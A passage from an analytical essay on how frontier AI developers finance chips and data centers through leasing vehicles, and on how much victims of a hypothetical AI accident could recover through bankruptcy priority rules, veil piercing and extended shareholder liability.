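The short leases help keep Meta's recorded debt low, because a company counts only the rent it is reasonably certain to pay. But the guarantee makes leaving much less attractive than a four-year lease suggests. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026) cites an estimate by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan that the guaranteed value always exceeds the remaining debt. If he is right, the bondholders depend on Meta's ability to pay almost as much as if they had lent to it directly. The blogger findvalue23 adds in *Study* that Meta must pay full rent even if construction is late, and must cover any costs above 105 percent of the budget.

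Suppose Meta became insolvent while the vehicle owed $25bn, and the campus sold for $15bn. Blue Owl's funds and Meta would lose their ownership stakes, but these would absorb little of the loss because the vehicle has only about $2.5bn of equity, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025). The bondholders would receive the $15bn and, if the cap allowed it, the vehicle would claim the other $10bn from Meta. If Meta's unsecured creditors recovered 40% of what they were owed, the vehicle would collect $4bn and the bondholders would lose $6bn.

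Anyone with a claim against Meta for an AI accident would also get 40 cents on the dollar. They couldn't seize the campus, and they would have to share Meta's other assets with the vehicle. They might still recover a good amount from the chips, because the roughly $27bn budget covers buildings, power, cooling and network connections, and any computers that Meta bought for the campus with its own money would belong to Meta.

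### Chips for xAI and Anthropic

Financing vehicles can own chips as well as buildings. In January 2026, Apollo (2026), an investment firm, announced that it had led $3.5bn of funding for a $5.4bn purchase of Nvidia chips and other equipment for xAI. A fund run by Valor Equity Partners provided the other $1.9bn. The vehicle that bought the equipment leases it to xAI for five years on a "triple-net" basis, so xAI pays for upkeep, insurance and taxes as well as rent.

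SpaceX guaranteed the lease after it bought xAI, according to Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*. If xAI alone failed, SpaceX would still have to make the lease payments. If SpaceX failed too, Valor's investors would take the first losses. At the start, the equipment could fall in value by about 35 percent before the lenders lost anything.

Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is also a SpaceX director. Entities connected to Valor held 7.3 percent of SpaceX's Class A shares before its public sale, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. JBizNews' *Musk Ally Gracias Poised for $100 Billion SpaceX Windfall* (2026) reports that three such leases commit SpaceX to nearly $20bn of payments, and that SpaceX's auditor made it record about $9bn of this as debt because the leases worked like loans. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* puts the lease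 obligations at more than $20bn.

The vehicle that leases Google chips to Anthropic is much larger, with $34.5bn of debt, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic rents the chips for five years, and its rent repays the lenders. Broadcom, which helps design the chips and sells them, backs $30bn of the debt. If Anthropic defaults and selling the chips doesn't raise enough, Broadcom has to pay the shortfall, up to a reported maximum of $29bn. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Broadcom disclosed this guarantee in a securities filing that identified Anthropic only as "a customer".

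| | Hyperion | xAI's chips | Anthropic's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Joint venture, 80% Blue Owl funds and 20% Meta | Vehicle funded by Valor | Vehicle set up by an Apollo business |
| Debt | $27.3bn | $3.5bn | $34.5bn |
| Lease | 4 years, renewable | 5 years | 5 years |
| Who pays if rent stops | Meta, under its own guarantee | SpaceX | Broadcom, for most of the debt |
| Interest rate | about 6.6% | about 7.4% | 5.75% on the largest part, 8.5% on the riskiest |

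The lenders behind the other $4.5bn of Anthropic's deal lack Broadcom's support and are paid last when the vehicle sells the chips. They charge 8.5 percent, compared with 5.75 percent for most of the protected debt, which adds about $124m a year in interest. Unlike the people whom an Anthropic model might injure, lenders who see a risk can ask for a higher interest rate or a guarantor.

If Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle owed $26bn to the protected lenders and $4bn to the unprotected ones, and the chips sold for $12bn, the protected lenders would take all $12bn and Broadcom would pay them the other $14bn. The unprotected lenders would get nothing unless the vehicle recovered money from Anthropic. Guarantors can normally reclaim what they pay from the company they guaranteed, so Anthropic would still face claims for the $18bn shortfall.

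Broadcom therefore has a strong reason to care whether Anthropic survives, and might press the company to avoid an accident that could ruin it. Broadcom has less reason to care about harm to outsiders that wouldn't interrupt the rent payments.

Anthropic's data centers use similar financing. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2bn to build sites and rent them to Fluidstack, which supplies Anthropic. Google promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. Across ten projects, Google could owe up to $44bn but records $815m of this on its balance sheet, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*.

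### How much these vehicles have borrowed

Published totals vary widely because they include different things. EnterpriseAM's *How off-balance-sheet financing is masking the true cost of the AI boom* reports that the Financial Times counted more than $120bn of data center debt in financing vehicles, about two-thirds of it for Oracle. Adding the later vehicle for Anthropic's chips would bring that total to at least $150bn.

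Broader counts include rent that companies have promised to pay. *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Nikkei estimate that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle have $1.65tn in obligations they do not show as debt. Huxiu's *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026) reaches $2.13tn by adding commitments to buy equipment and construct buildings.

*The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) gives the most recent figures. It puts debt issued for the American buildout at more than $680bn by October 2026, and says the Federal Reserve counts over $3tn more in leases and guarantees. The $680bn includes ordinary company bonds, so it overstates what the financing vehicles alone have borrowed.

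The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but mostly stay off company balance sheets. It also warned that losses could spread to banks, which provide credit to the financing companies (Insurance Journal, 2026). Pension funds and insurers hold much of the debt, so a developer's failure could hurt many households that own none of its shares.

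### What renting does to victims

A developer that rents its chips has fewer assets for victims to seize, and the chips' owner becomes a creditor that competes with victims for those assets. Whether victims end up worse off depends on what the developer does with the money it saves by renting.

Suppose a developer has $80bn in cash and needs $40bn of chips. Soon after it gets them, one of its models causes $500bn of harm. The developer's future profits vanish, and the chips fall to half their purchase price. The table assumes that unsecured creditors rank equally.

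| How the developer gets the chips | Assets left for unsecured creditors | Claim competing with victims | Victims collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys them with cash | $60bn | none | $60bn |
| Buys them with a $40bn loan secured on the chips | $80bn | $20bn | $77bn |
| Rents them and keeps its cash | $80bn | $20bn | $77bn |
| Rents them and spends $40bn on research | $40bn | $20bn | $38bn |

Renting has the same effect here as borrowing against the chips. In both cases the chips' owner or the lender takes them, sells them for $20bn and claims the other $20bn from the developer. If the developer keeps the cash it would have spent on chips, victims do better than if it had bought them outright, because an accident reduces the value of chips but not of cash. Victims do much worse if renting lets the developer spend that cash on something it can't sell afterward.

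The last row is probably the most realistic, since developers rent mainly to grow faster than their cash would allow. Anthropic announced its $50bn computing plan when its annualized revenue was below $9bn. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's later filing showed $417bn of future leases for computing and infrastructure. A tenth of that would be twice the competing claim in the example.

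### What a chip vehicle does not protect

None of these vehicles protects Anthropic, Meta or xAI from being sued. Victims would sue the company that trained and released the model, and that company is equally liable for its mistakes whether it rents or owns its chips. The vehicle itself would rarely be liable, just as a bank that owns a leased truck usually doesn't pay for the driver's accident.

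To protect its shareholders, a developer would have to put the dangerous work in a company with few assets. A subsidiary that only sold access to a model wouldn't achieve this, because victims could still sue the parent for designing the model badly. If the subsidiary also trained the model, it would normally own the model, which could be the group's most valuable asset. The parent could try to keep ownership and license the model to the subsidiary, but it would need to stay out of the decisions that made the model dangerous. A frontier developer would find this difficult when its best researchers and computing budget serve the whole group.

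Some developers already belong to larger groups, including Google DeepMind (Alphabet) and xAI (SpaceX). Estimates of what Alphabet or SpaceX could pay therefore assume that victims can collect from the whole group. SpaceX has given xAI's chip lenders a written guarantee, but someone harmed by xAI's model Grok has no such guarantee and would need to show that SpaceX was liable too.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes dividing liability much more finely, among companies that humans own but AI agents run, each with its own property and computing power. The agents would have a reason to avoid causing harm, because damages would use up resources they need for their goals. But many such companies could be too poor to pay for a serious accident. The human owners could also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

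### When courts look through the structure

Courts sometimes ignore the separation between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The test varies by state. Victims usually have to show that the owner treated the company's money and decisions as their own, and that respecting the separation would be unjust. It helps the victims' case if the company has too little money to pay damages, but that is rarely enough by itself.

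New York's highest court showed how hard it can be to hold a company's owner personally liable in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). A taxi had hit a pedestrian. The man who owned the taxi's company allegedly owned ten such companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The court held that splitting up the business and insuring it thinly was not enough to make the owner personally liable. The pedestrian would have to show that the owner was really running the business in his personal capacity.

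Robert Thompson studied about 1,600 veil-piercing decisions in 1991. Courts pierced the veil in about 40 percent of them, but he found no case where they did so against a public company's shareholders. They pierced it in 31 percent of tort cases and 42 percent of contract cases, which is surprising because tort victims had no chance to protect themselves in advance. Cases that reach a decision aren't a random sample, so we can't infer from these percentages how a typical victim would fare.

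A parent can also be liable for its own actions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the government wanted a parent company to help pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's chemical plant in Michigan. The Supreme Court held that the parent would be directly liable if it had managed the plant's pollution or waste, but not merely for owning and supervising the subsidiary. The Court sent the case back partly because a manager who worked only for the parent had played a large role in the plant's environmental affairs.

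The decision interpreted a pollution law, but ordinary tort law also holds a parent responsible for its own negligence. If SpaceX's engineers ran the safety tests for an xAI model, or its executives overruled warnings about a release, victims could sue SpaceX for that conduct without piercing the corporate veil. Such a suit is probably more promising for them than veil piercing. The drawback is that a parent can reduce its own legal risk by staying out of its subsidiary's safety decisions.

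### Pollution after the Bestfoods decision

Akey and Appel found that subsidiaries polluted more in the regions where the *Bestfoods* decision gave their parent companies new protection. They used the Environmental Protection Agency's Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants report how much of each toxic chemical they release. They compared the change in emissions at subsidiaries' plants in affected regions with the change in other regions. If emissions rose by 9 percent in the affected regions and 2 percent elsewhere, they would attribute an increase of about 7 percent to the decision. National changes, such as a recession or a new federal rule, would largely cancel out.

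The 5 to 9 percent increase in emissions was also related to how executives' pay rewarded risk. It was concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries, which had the strongest reason to respond. The comparison would be misleading if emissions in the affected regions had been about to rise anyway, but that would not easily explain why the increase was concentrated there.

### Moving assets or liabilities to another company

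Courts can also reverse a fraudulent transfer, in which a company moves assets out of its creditors' reach. Creditors can win without proving fraud if the company gave up property for much less than it was worth and was insolvent or had unreasonably little money left. Federal bankruptcy law covers transfers from the previous two years, and most state laws cover the previous four.

The energy company Kerr-McGee moved its oil and gas business into a new company and left its old chemicals business with decades of environmental claims. In 2006 it finished spinning off the chemicals business as Tronox, which went bankrupt three years later. A judge found the transfer fraudulent, and Anadarko, which had bought the oil business, settled for $5.15bn in 2014.

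This law is less likely to apply to ordinary chip vehicles. If a vehicle buys new chips from a manufacturer and charges the developer a fair rent, the developer hasn't given anything away. A court could more easily reverse a transfer of models or cash that the developer made to a sister company after an accident. Transfers made years before an accident are harder to reverse, because the victims had no claims at the time and usually have to show that the developer meant to cheat future creditors or left itself with too little capital.

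Courts may also decide that a lease is really a loan. The developer would then own the chips, and any value above the remaining debt would go to its other creditors. The auditor's treatment of xAI's leases suggests this could matter, although accounting rules don't bind a bankruptcy judge.

Johnson & Johnson tried to move the liabilities instead. In 2021 it faced about 38,000 claims that its talc powder had caused cancer, which it denied. Texas law lets a company split in two and choose which half gets each asset and debt. Johnson & Johnson divided its consumer subsidiary this way and put the talc claims into a new company, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. The filing paused most of the lawsuits, although Johnson & Johnson was worth more than $400bn and did not file for bankruptcy itself.

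It had also promised to cover LTL's talc costs up to the value of the consumer business, about $61.5bn. Without such a promise, the split would have been an obvious target for a fraudulent-transfer claim. But in January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the bankruptcy dismissed because, with that much money available, LTL wasn't in financial distress. LTL filed again about two hours after the dismissal took effect in April, with weaker financial backing and a proposed settlement of $8.9bn. A judge dismissed that case too. In March 2025 another judge rejected a third attempt, made through a different subsidiary, partly because of problems with the claimants' vote.

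Other companies have had more success. Georgia-Pacific moved its asbestos claims into a new company, Bestwall, in 2017, and courts in a different region let Bestwall's bankruptcy delay the claims for years. An AI developer could try the same after an accident. At 5 percent interest, delaying a $20bn payment for five years would save it about $4.3bn if the court didn't add interest. Meanwhile, victims would be waiting for money to repair their homes or pay for medical care.

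## Victims and secured lenders in a developer's bankruptcy

LTL and Bestwall went into bankruptcy while their parent companies stayed solvent. A frontier developer that owed more than it could raise would have to file for bankruptcy itself, and federal law would then determine how much of its money went to victims.

An American company can file for two main kinds of bankruptcy. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee sells everything and distributes the money. In a Chapter 11 reorganization, the business usually keeps running while its creditors vote on a plan that gives them cash, new debt or shares. The order in which creditors are paid in a liquidation matters in both, because a creditor who votes against a Chapter 11 plan can insist on receiving at least as much as a liquidation would have paid.

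### The order of payment

1. **Secured lenders** take the value of their collateral. Under the U.S. Code's *Determination of secured status*, any debt above that value becomes an unsecured claim. The same rule protects a creditor that also owes money to the bankrupt company, since it can deduct one debt from the other. A cloud provider that resells a developer's models could keep some of its customers' payments this way.
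2. **The costs of the case** include lawyers' fees, wages and the computing that the company uses after it files. The Bankruptcy Appellate Panel for the First Circuit places these costs first among the unsecured claims.
3. **Priority claims** include most taxes and a limited amount of recent wages for each employee.
4. **Ordinary unsecured creditors** include tort victims, suppliers and most bondholders. They all receive the same fraction of their claims.
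5. **Late claims, penalties and interest** come next, in that order. A victim who files late because nobody told them about the case can still join the ordinary creditors.
6. **Shareholders** receive anything left over.

Congress has made a few exceptions for injured people. When a railroad reorganizes, the U.S. Code's *Priority claims* treats claims for injury and death as costs of the case, so they are paid before ordinary creditors' claims. Victims of drunk drivers also have priority. No similar rule covers people harmed by an AI system.

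The U.S. Code's *Distribution of property of the estate* ranks punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, behind all ordinary claims. If a jury added $400bn of punitive damages to $400bn of compensation, the victims would collect none of the added money until every supplier and lender had been paid in full. Government fines rank equally low, so a regulator's fine can't reduce the victims' compensation.

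### Putting a figure on victims' claims

Thousands of lawsuits might be pending when a developer files for bankruptcy. The U.S. Code's *Allowance of claims or interests* requires the court to estimate any claim that would take too long to resolve. People with claims for injury or death can still insist that an ordinary federal court decide what each of them receives. In large cases, the bankruptcy court therefore often uses an estimate of the claims' total value, and a trust later pays individuals.

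If a trust underestimates its total claims, the people who claim last receive less. Suppose a trust receives $100bn, expects $400bn of claims, and pays 25 percent of the first $200bn. If another $300bn of claims then arrives, instead of the expected $200bn, the trust has $50bn left and can pay only about 17 percent of them. Trusts therefore often start with low payments and raise them later.

Some victims may not yet know they are injured. In asbestos cases, courts appoint a representative for people who will become ill in the future, and a trust keeps money for them. An AI accident might create a similar problem if criminals stole a copy of a model and used it for years. Courts have not settled whether people injured by the stolen copy after the developer's bankruptcy would have a claim in that bankruptcy.

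### Broken leases and computing contracts

A bankrupt company can abandon contracts it no longer wants. The other party can then claim damages. The U.S. Code treats this claim as if it had existed before the bankruptcy, so it ranks equally with victims' claims. A computing supplier would normally claim the price the developer had promised, minus whatever the supplier could save, or could earn by renting the machines to someone else.

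Landlords can claim much less. If a company breaks a lease of land or buildings, the landlord can claim future rent only up to the larger of one year's rent or 15 percent of the rest of the lease, with the 15 percent limited to three years' rent. The landlord can also claim unpaid rent from before the bankruptcy. For a data center lease with 15 years left at $2bn a year, the cap on future rent is $4.5bn instead of the full $30bn.

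The notes to the law give two historical reasons for the cap on landlords' claims. Landlords' losses were hard to prove, and landlords get their buildings back. A company that rents out chips also gets them back, but the cap doesn't apply to chip rentals or to contracts for computing services. Chips lose value much faster than buildings, which gives their owner a better reason to claim more but hardly justifies having no limit.

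The cap applies only to a true lease. If the tenant takes on nearly all the risks of ownership, or can buy the building at the end for almost nothing, a court may treat the lease as a loan, and the cap then does not apply to the supposed landlord.

### What victims of the example developer would recover

Suppose an accident ruins the example developer, which was worth $1,000bn, and leaves it owing victims $400bn. Its chips and buildings secure $50bn of loans but now fetch $40bn, down from $60bn. Its cash and the sale of its models and customer contracts provide another $150bn after the costs of the case and the priority claims. It abandons its $300bn of computing contracts. The suppliers can recover $110bn by renting the machines to others, so they claim the remaining $190bn.

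The secured lenders take the $40bn and have an unsecured claim for the other $10bn. Unsecured claims therefore total $600bn, and the $150bn covers 25 percent of each. The table compares this with two proposed changes to the law.

| Creditor | Current law | Victims ahead of other unsecured creditors | Victims ahead of secured lenders too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims, owed $400bn | $100bn (25%) | $150bn (37.5%) | $190bn (47.5%) |
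| Computing suppliers, owed $190bn | $47.5bn | none | none |
| Secured lenders, owed $50bn | $42.5bn | $40bn | none |
| Shareholders | none | none | none |

Even if victims were paid first, they would lose more than half of what the company owed them. Paying them first would change how the company's assets are divided but wouldn't increase the total.

The computing contracts reduce victims' recovery more than the secured loans do. If the lenders lost their priority over the collateral and shared equally with other creditors, victims would recover about $119bn. They would recover the same amount under current law if the computing suppliers' claims were half as large. Without any supplier claims, they would recover about $146bn.

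If $100bn of the $190bn were rent on 15-year data center leases, the lease cap would reduce that $100bn to $15bn, and victims would recover about $117bn. They would gain almost as much from this as they would if the lenders lost their special rights.

Anthropic's contractual commitments are even larger relative to its debt. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the company had only $6.2bn of debt, compared with the roughly $900bn it has promised to spend on computing and infrastructure. If suppliers could claim a fifth of that after a bankruptcy, the company would owe them $180bn, about 29 times the debt.

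### When chip prices fall quickly

Lenders protect themselves from falling chip prices by lending less than the chips cost and requiring fast repayment. The next table assumes that the example developer's $60bn of collateral is all chips, which lose 30 percent of their value each year. It also assumes that the company repays a fifth of its $50bn loan a year and that an accident immediately cuts chip prices by another third.

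| Years since purchase | Chips before the accident | Loan balance | Chips after the accident | Lenders' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60bn | $50bn | $40bn | $10bn |
| 1 | $42bn | $40bn | $28bn | $12bn |
| 2 | $29bn | $30bn | $20bn | $10bn |
| 3 | $21bn | $20bn | $14bn | $6bn |

The repayments roughly keep pace with the value chips lose through normal wear and the arrival of better ones, but they don't protect lenders from a sudden drop in demand. An accident that made customers distrust AI generally would cause such a drop, and every lender would be selling similar chips at the same time.

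If the chips in the example became worthless, victims would lose much less than lenders. The victims' recovery would fall from $100bn to about $94bn, while the lenders' would fall from $42.5bn to about $12bn. The difference between their losses would be smaller if the developer had borrowed more, because the lenders would have a larger shortfall competing with the victims' claims.

Delay is more of a problem. Bankruptcy stops lenders from seizing their collateral, but *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026) notes that American law also tries to preserve its value for them during the case. If the company kept $40bn of chips for a year and they lost 30 percent of their value, it might have to pay the lenders $12bn from its cash to compensate them. The victims' recovery would then drop to $92bn, unless the chips had earned enough to cover the cost. A quick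 sale avoids this expense, but the business may be worth very little to a buyer without computers to run its models.

### PG&E's wildfire victims

PG&E supplies electricity to much of northern California. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims for a series of wildfires that included the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Its reorganization plan took effect in July 2020 and provided $25.5bn for wildfire claims.

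| Claimants | Settlement | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Individual victims | $13.5bn | Half in cash, half in PG&E shares |
| Insurers that had paid their customers | $11bn, for claims of about $20bn | Cash |
| Local governments | $1bn | Cash |

The victims' trust was supposed to receive shares worth $6.75bn, but they were worth little more than $4bn when it received them. The price later rose, and the trust sold its shares gradually. It first paid 30 percent of each approved claim and had raised this to about 70 percent by late 2024. People who lost their homes in the October 2017 fires waited more than three years for their first substantial payments.

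Most of PG&E's bondholders were unsecured, so they ranked equally with the victims. Yet the bondholders got their money back or received new bonds for the full amount, and the old shareholders kept part of the company. The victims had voted for a fixed settlement that ended their claims against PG&E and later proved too small. Equal rank protects victims only if the settlement reflects the true size of their claims.

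The shares also made the victims less diversified. Their trust owned about 22 percent of PG&E, so another fire could have reduced their compensation for the previous one. The plan left families who had lost their homes with a large investment risk, contrary to the best-risk-bearer argument.

PG&E could pay as much as it did partly because its customers had few other ways to get electricity. If a frontier developer gave its victims shares, the value of those shares would depend on customers continuing to use its models after the accident, when many could easily switch to a competitor.

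### Purdue's opioid victims

Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. In his dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in the case, Justice Kavanaugh put the company's assets at about $1.8bn and the claims against it at more than $40tn. The federal government had a $2bn claim that ranked ahead of the victims' claims, so in a liquidation it could have taken all of the company's assets.

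Most of the settlement money therefore had to come from the owners, the Sackler family, who had taken about $11bn out of the company in earlier years. The Supreme Court rejected the first plan because it would have protected the family from lawsuits by people who hadn't agreed to give up their claims.

In November 2025 a judge approved a new plan worth about $7.4bn, with most of the family's payments spread over 15 years. State and local governments get most of the money, largely for treating and preventing addiction. About $865m is for individual victims, who had waited more than six years for the approval. Many of them could expect roughly $8,000 or $16,000 before legal fees, depending on how long they had taken the drug.

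The example developer's victims do better than Purdue's because its business still has $190bn of assets to distribute after the accident, but worse than PG&E's because the business has lost most of its value.

### Proposals to put victims first

David Leebron argued in *Limited Liability, Tort Victims, and Creditors* (1991) that tort victims should be paid before secured lenders, because lenders can protect themselves in advance and victims can't. When a company pledges its assets to lenders, it gets cheaper loans partly at the expense of people it might injure. If victims were paid first, lenders would charge dangerous companies more, which would give those companies a reason to become safer.

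Bebchuk and Fried (1996), in *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy*, took a broader approach. They argued that full priority for secured lenders encourages companies to pledge too many assets and to take too little care, and proposed giving lenders only partial priority. Bebchuk and Fried (1997), in a reply to critics, discussed three versions:

- A fixed fraction of each secured claim keeps its priority, and the rest becomes unsecured.
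- Creditors who couldn't adjust their terms, such as tort victims, receive as much as they would if no lender had collateral.
- A secured lender comes ahead only of unsecured creditors who have explicitly agreed to this.

In the example, the first version would raise the victims' recovery only to about $105bn if three-quarters of the secured claim kept its priority. The second would raise it to about $119bn. Leebron's rule would raise it to $190bn, but much of that gain would come from placing victims ahead of the computing suppliers.

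Critics worry that paying victims before secured lenders would make credit more expensive. Suppose the accident has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Under current law, the example developer's secured lenders would lose $7.5bn in the accident, so their expected loss is $75m a year. If victims came first, the lenders could lose all $50bn, which would raise their expected loss to $500m a year. They would need about $425m more in interest each year to cover the difference, or 0.85 percent of the loan. A company worth $1,000bn could manage that expense. Society already bears this cost, because victims carry the risk without being paid for it.

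The true increase could be larger, since lenders know little about the chance of an AI disaster and might demand much more than the expected loss. Smaller developers might be unable to borrow at all. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez cite evidence that French banks, whose collateral gives them less protection in bankruptcy, ask for more collateral than German and British banks. Steven Schwarcz, another critic, argued that new secured loans often help unsecured creditors too, because a company with enough cash is less likely to fail.

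The two sides also disagree about monitoring. Bebchuk and Fried think that fully protected lenders watch their collateral and pay little attention to how the company behaves, so weaker protection would make them more vigilant. Defenders of priority reply that secured lenders already monitor borrowers in ways that benefit everyone. Neither argument is very convincing for frontier AI, because lenders that finance chips know how to value them but few could tell whether a new model was safe. They could, however, require an outside safety audit before lending, as mortgage lenders require a survey of a house.

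Higher interest can also weaken the owners' incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose an entrepreneur borrows $100m for a business that has a 20 percent chance of causing a serious accident. The business will be worth $100m if the accident happens and $150m if it doesn't. A secured lender gets its $100m back either way, so the entrepreneur keeps $50m if there is no accident. If victims come first and take everything after an accident, the lender has to ask for a repayment of $125m to break even. The entrepreneur then keeps only $25m by avoiding an accident, and so has half as much financial reason to be careful.

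*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) finds that, for a given amount of borrowing, secured debt gives the entrepreneur a better incentive to take care than junior debt or outside shareholders would, but that the entrepreneur borrows too much of it. Giving victims priority prevents the excessive borrowing but weakens the incentive to take care, so Che and Spier prefer to limit how much debt can rank ahead of victims. The effect on care would be small at the example developer, because an extra $425m of interest a year is tiny compared with the $1,000bn its owners could lose.

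Lenders could also avoid a new priority rule by owning the assets and renting them to developers, as separate companies already do with chips. Bebchuk and Fried's critics raised this objection in the 1990s. It is much stronger for AI developers because they rent so much of their equipment, so a rule that covered only secured loans would hardly affect Anthropic.

The milder reform, which places victims ahead of other unsecured creditors, avoids much of this trouble. It would give the example developer's victims another $50bn and cost the secured lenders only $2.5bn. The computing suppliers would pay the rest. These are large companies that negotiated their contracts, and they could ask for higher prices, deposits or a guarantee. Some would probably ask for collateral instead, which would put them back ahead of the victims, so the reform would also need to limit new collateral.

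Spain gives tort victims priority over ordinary unsecured creditors, though not over lenders' collateral. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez note that American courts award much larger damages than courts elsewhere, which partly makes up for victims' lack of priority because a larger claim gets a larger share. Larger awards help victims only when they compete with other kinds of creditors, because when nearly all the claims come from victims, larger awards don't increase the total available to pay them.

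*Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem* (Buccola and Macey, 2021) suggests letting tort claims survive bankruptcy instead of giving them higher priority. At present, a buyer can usually acquire a bankrupt business free of its old debts. If the claims stayed with the business, someone buying a developer worth $500bn with $400bn of unpaid claims would offer about $100bn and pay the victims later. Victims would in effect be paid ahead of lenders, but only if the business survived. If its staff left for a competitor and the trustee sold the chips separately, the victims would have no continuing business to sue.

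Lawmakers could also leave priority unchanged and require more insurance. Douglas Baird, a bankruptcy scholar, accepted that companies can shift risk to victims by pledging assets, but thought lawmakers could solve the problem without changing lenders' rights. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez also prefer adequate insurance where it exists, and see priority for victims as second best, for industries without it. Frontier AI currently looks like such an industry, because insurers cover only a tiny part of a catastrophic loss.

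### Whether companies use secured debt against victims

If companies pledge assets to lenders to keep them from victims, those facing the most lawsuits should have the most secured debt. Listokin (2008), in *Is Secured Debt Used to Redistribute Value from Tort Claimants in Bankruptcy?*, tested this prediction on data from about 1990 to 2001 for more than 5,500 publicly traded manufacturers. To find firms facing many lawsuits, he identified tobacco companies, firms that asbestos claims later bankrupted, and industries that appeared in a legal database at least twice as often alongside "products liability" as alongside "breach of contract".

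| Companies | Secured debt as a share of all debt |
|---|---|
| Not facing unusual tort risk | 31% |
| Cigarette makers | 11% |
| Firms with large asbestos liabilities | 15% |
| Other industries the search identified | 24% |
| Drug and medical equipment makers | 33% |

The prediction failed for every group except drug and medical equipment makers. After controlling for size, growth prospects and other differences, Listokin found that the secured share of debt at tobacco and asbestos companies was about 25 percentage points lower than expected. Six firms within a year of a mass tort bankruptcy had only 7 percent of their debt secured, compared with 30 percent for 50 other failing firms, even though companies about to go bankrupt had the strongest reason to shield assets.

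Listokin suggests that these companies avoided secured debt because it makes a reorganization harder. Many had healthy businesses that could survive once they had settled the claims, and a lender with the right to seize a factory might prevent that. His samples included only ten tobacco companies and six asbestos companies. Still, the results for the most exposed companies are all consistent, and they are good evidence against the fear that large companies routinely use secured loans to cheat victims.

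Listokin's findings don't show that secured debt is harmless to victims. A lender takes the same collateral whether the company pledged it as protection against lawsuits or to get a cheaper loan, and Listokin accepts that paying victims before secured lenders would still give companies a stronger reason to prevent accidents. Frontier developers also differ from the companies he studied, most of which were mature and had steady incomes. A developer that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for computing has good business reasons, unrelated to lawsuits, to rent equipment or pledge what it owns.

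## Making shareholders pay beyond their investment

When the example developer went bankrupt, its victims recovered $100bn of the $400bn it owed them. The shareholders lost their shares, but many still had plenty of other money. Lawmakers could make them pay some or all of the unpaid $300bn through extended shareholder liability, meaning any rule that makes shareholders pay company debts beyond their investment.

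### Four designs

| Design | Who owes the missing $300bn | Which date counts | How victims collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | Any shareholder can owe all of it | In partnerships, the day the debt arose | They pursue the richest owners, who can then claim shares from the others |
| Pro rata liability | Every shareholder, in proportion to their shares | The day managers knew that claims were very likely, or the day victims filed them if that was earlier | A court bills everyone who held shares on that day |
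| Capped liability | Every shareholder in proportion, up to a fixed multiple of the holding | For American banks, roughly the day the bank failed | The official closing the company bills each shareholder |
| Controller liability | The people who control the company | The day of the wrongful act | Usually through one lawsuit |

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) is the best-known case for pro rata liability. It compares pro rata with joint liability using the example of a hotel company. A rich investor owns 5 percent, two hoteliers with no money own the rest, and a fire does $200m more damage than the company can pay for. The investor could owe the whole $200m under joint liability but would owe only $10m under pro rata liability, and the victims would not recover the other $190m.

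Joint liability gives the rich investor a strong reason to insist on fire insurance. But it would be unworkable for a large public company, because anyone with a single share could in principle owe the full amount. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore prefer pro rata liability, owed only to tort victims. Banks and suppliers, which can protect themselves by contract, would still have no claim on the shareholders.

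### What each owner would owe

The example developer was worth $1,000bn before the accident, so a $300bn shortfall comes to 30 cents for each dollar of stock. Someone who held $1,000 of stock owes $300, and a 15 percent owner owes $45bn.

| Owner | Stock before the accident | Other wealth | Bill | Most they can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household with 1 percent of its savings in the company | $2,000 | $198,000 | $600 | $600 |
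| Engineer at the company | $900,000 | $100,000 | $270,000 | $100,000 |
| Founder with 15 percent | $150bn | $17bn | $45bn | $17bn |
| Funds that together own 15 percent | $150bn | $14,850bn | $45bn | $45bn |

The household loses 1.3 percent of its savings, including its loss on the shares. The funds owe 0.3 percent of their assets. The founder's wealth was mostly in the same stock, which is now worthless, so the founder goes bankrupt and $28bn of the bill goes unpaid. Under pro rata liability, nobody else has to cover it.

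If the bill is m times the value of the original holding, an owner can pay it in full only if the part of their wealth in the company was no more than

1 / (1 + m).

Here m is 0.3, so anyone with less than about 77 percent of their wealth in the company can pay. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophic judgment would rarely exceed a public company's value by more than about five times. At m = 5 the limit drops to 17 percent, and most fund investors would still be well below it.

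Suppose funds and other companies own 60 percent of the developer, founders and employees in the position shown above own 30 percent, and people whom no court can reach own 10 percent. The court would collect about $213bn from shareholders, raising the victims' total recovery from $100bn to about $313bn.

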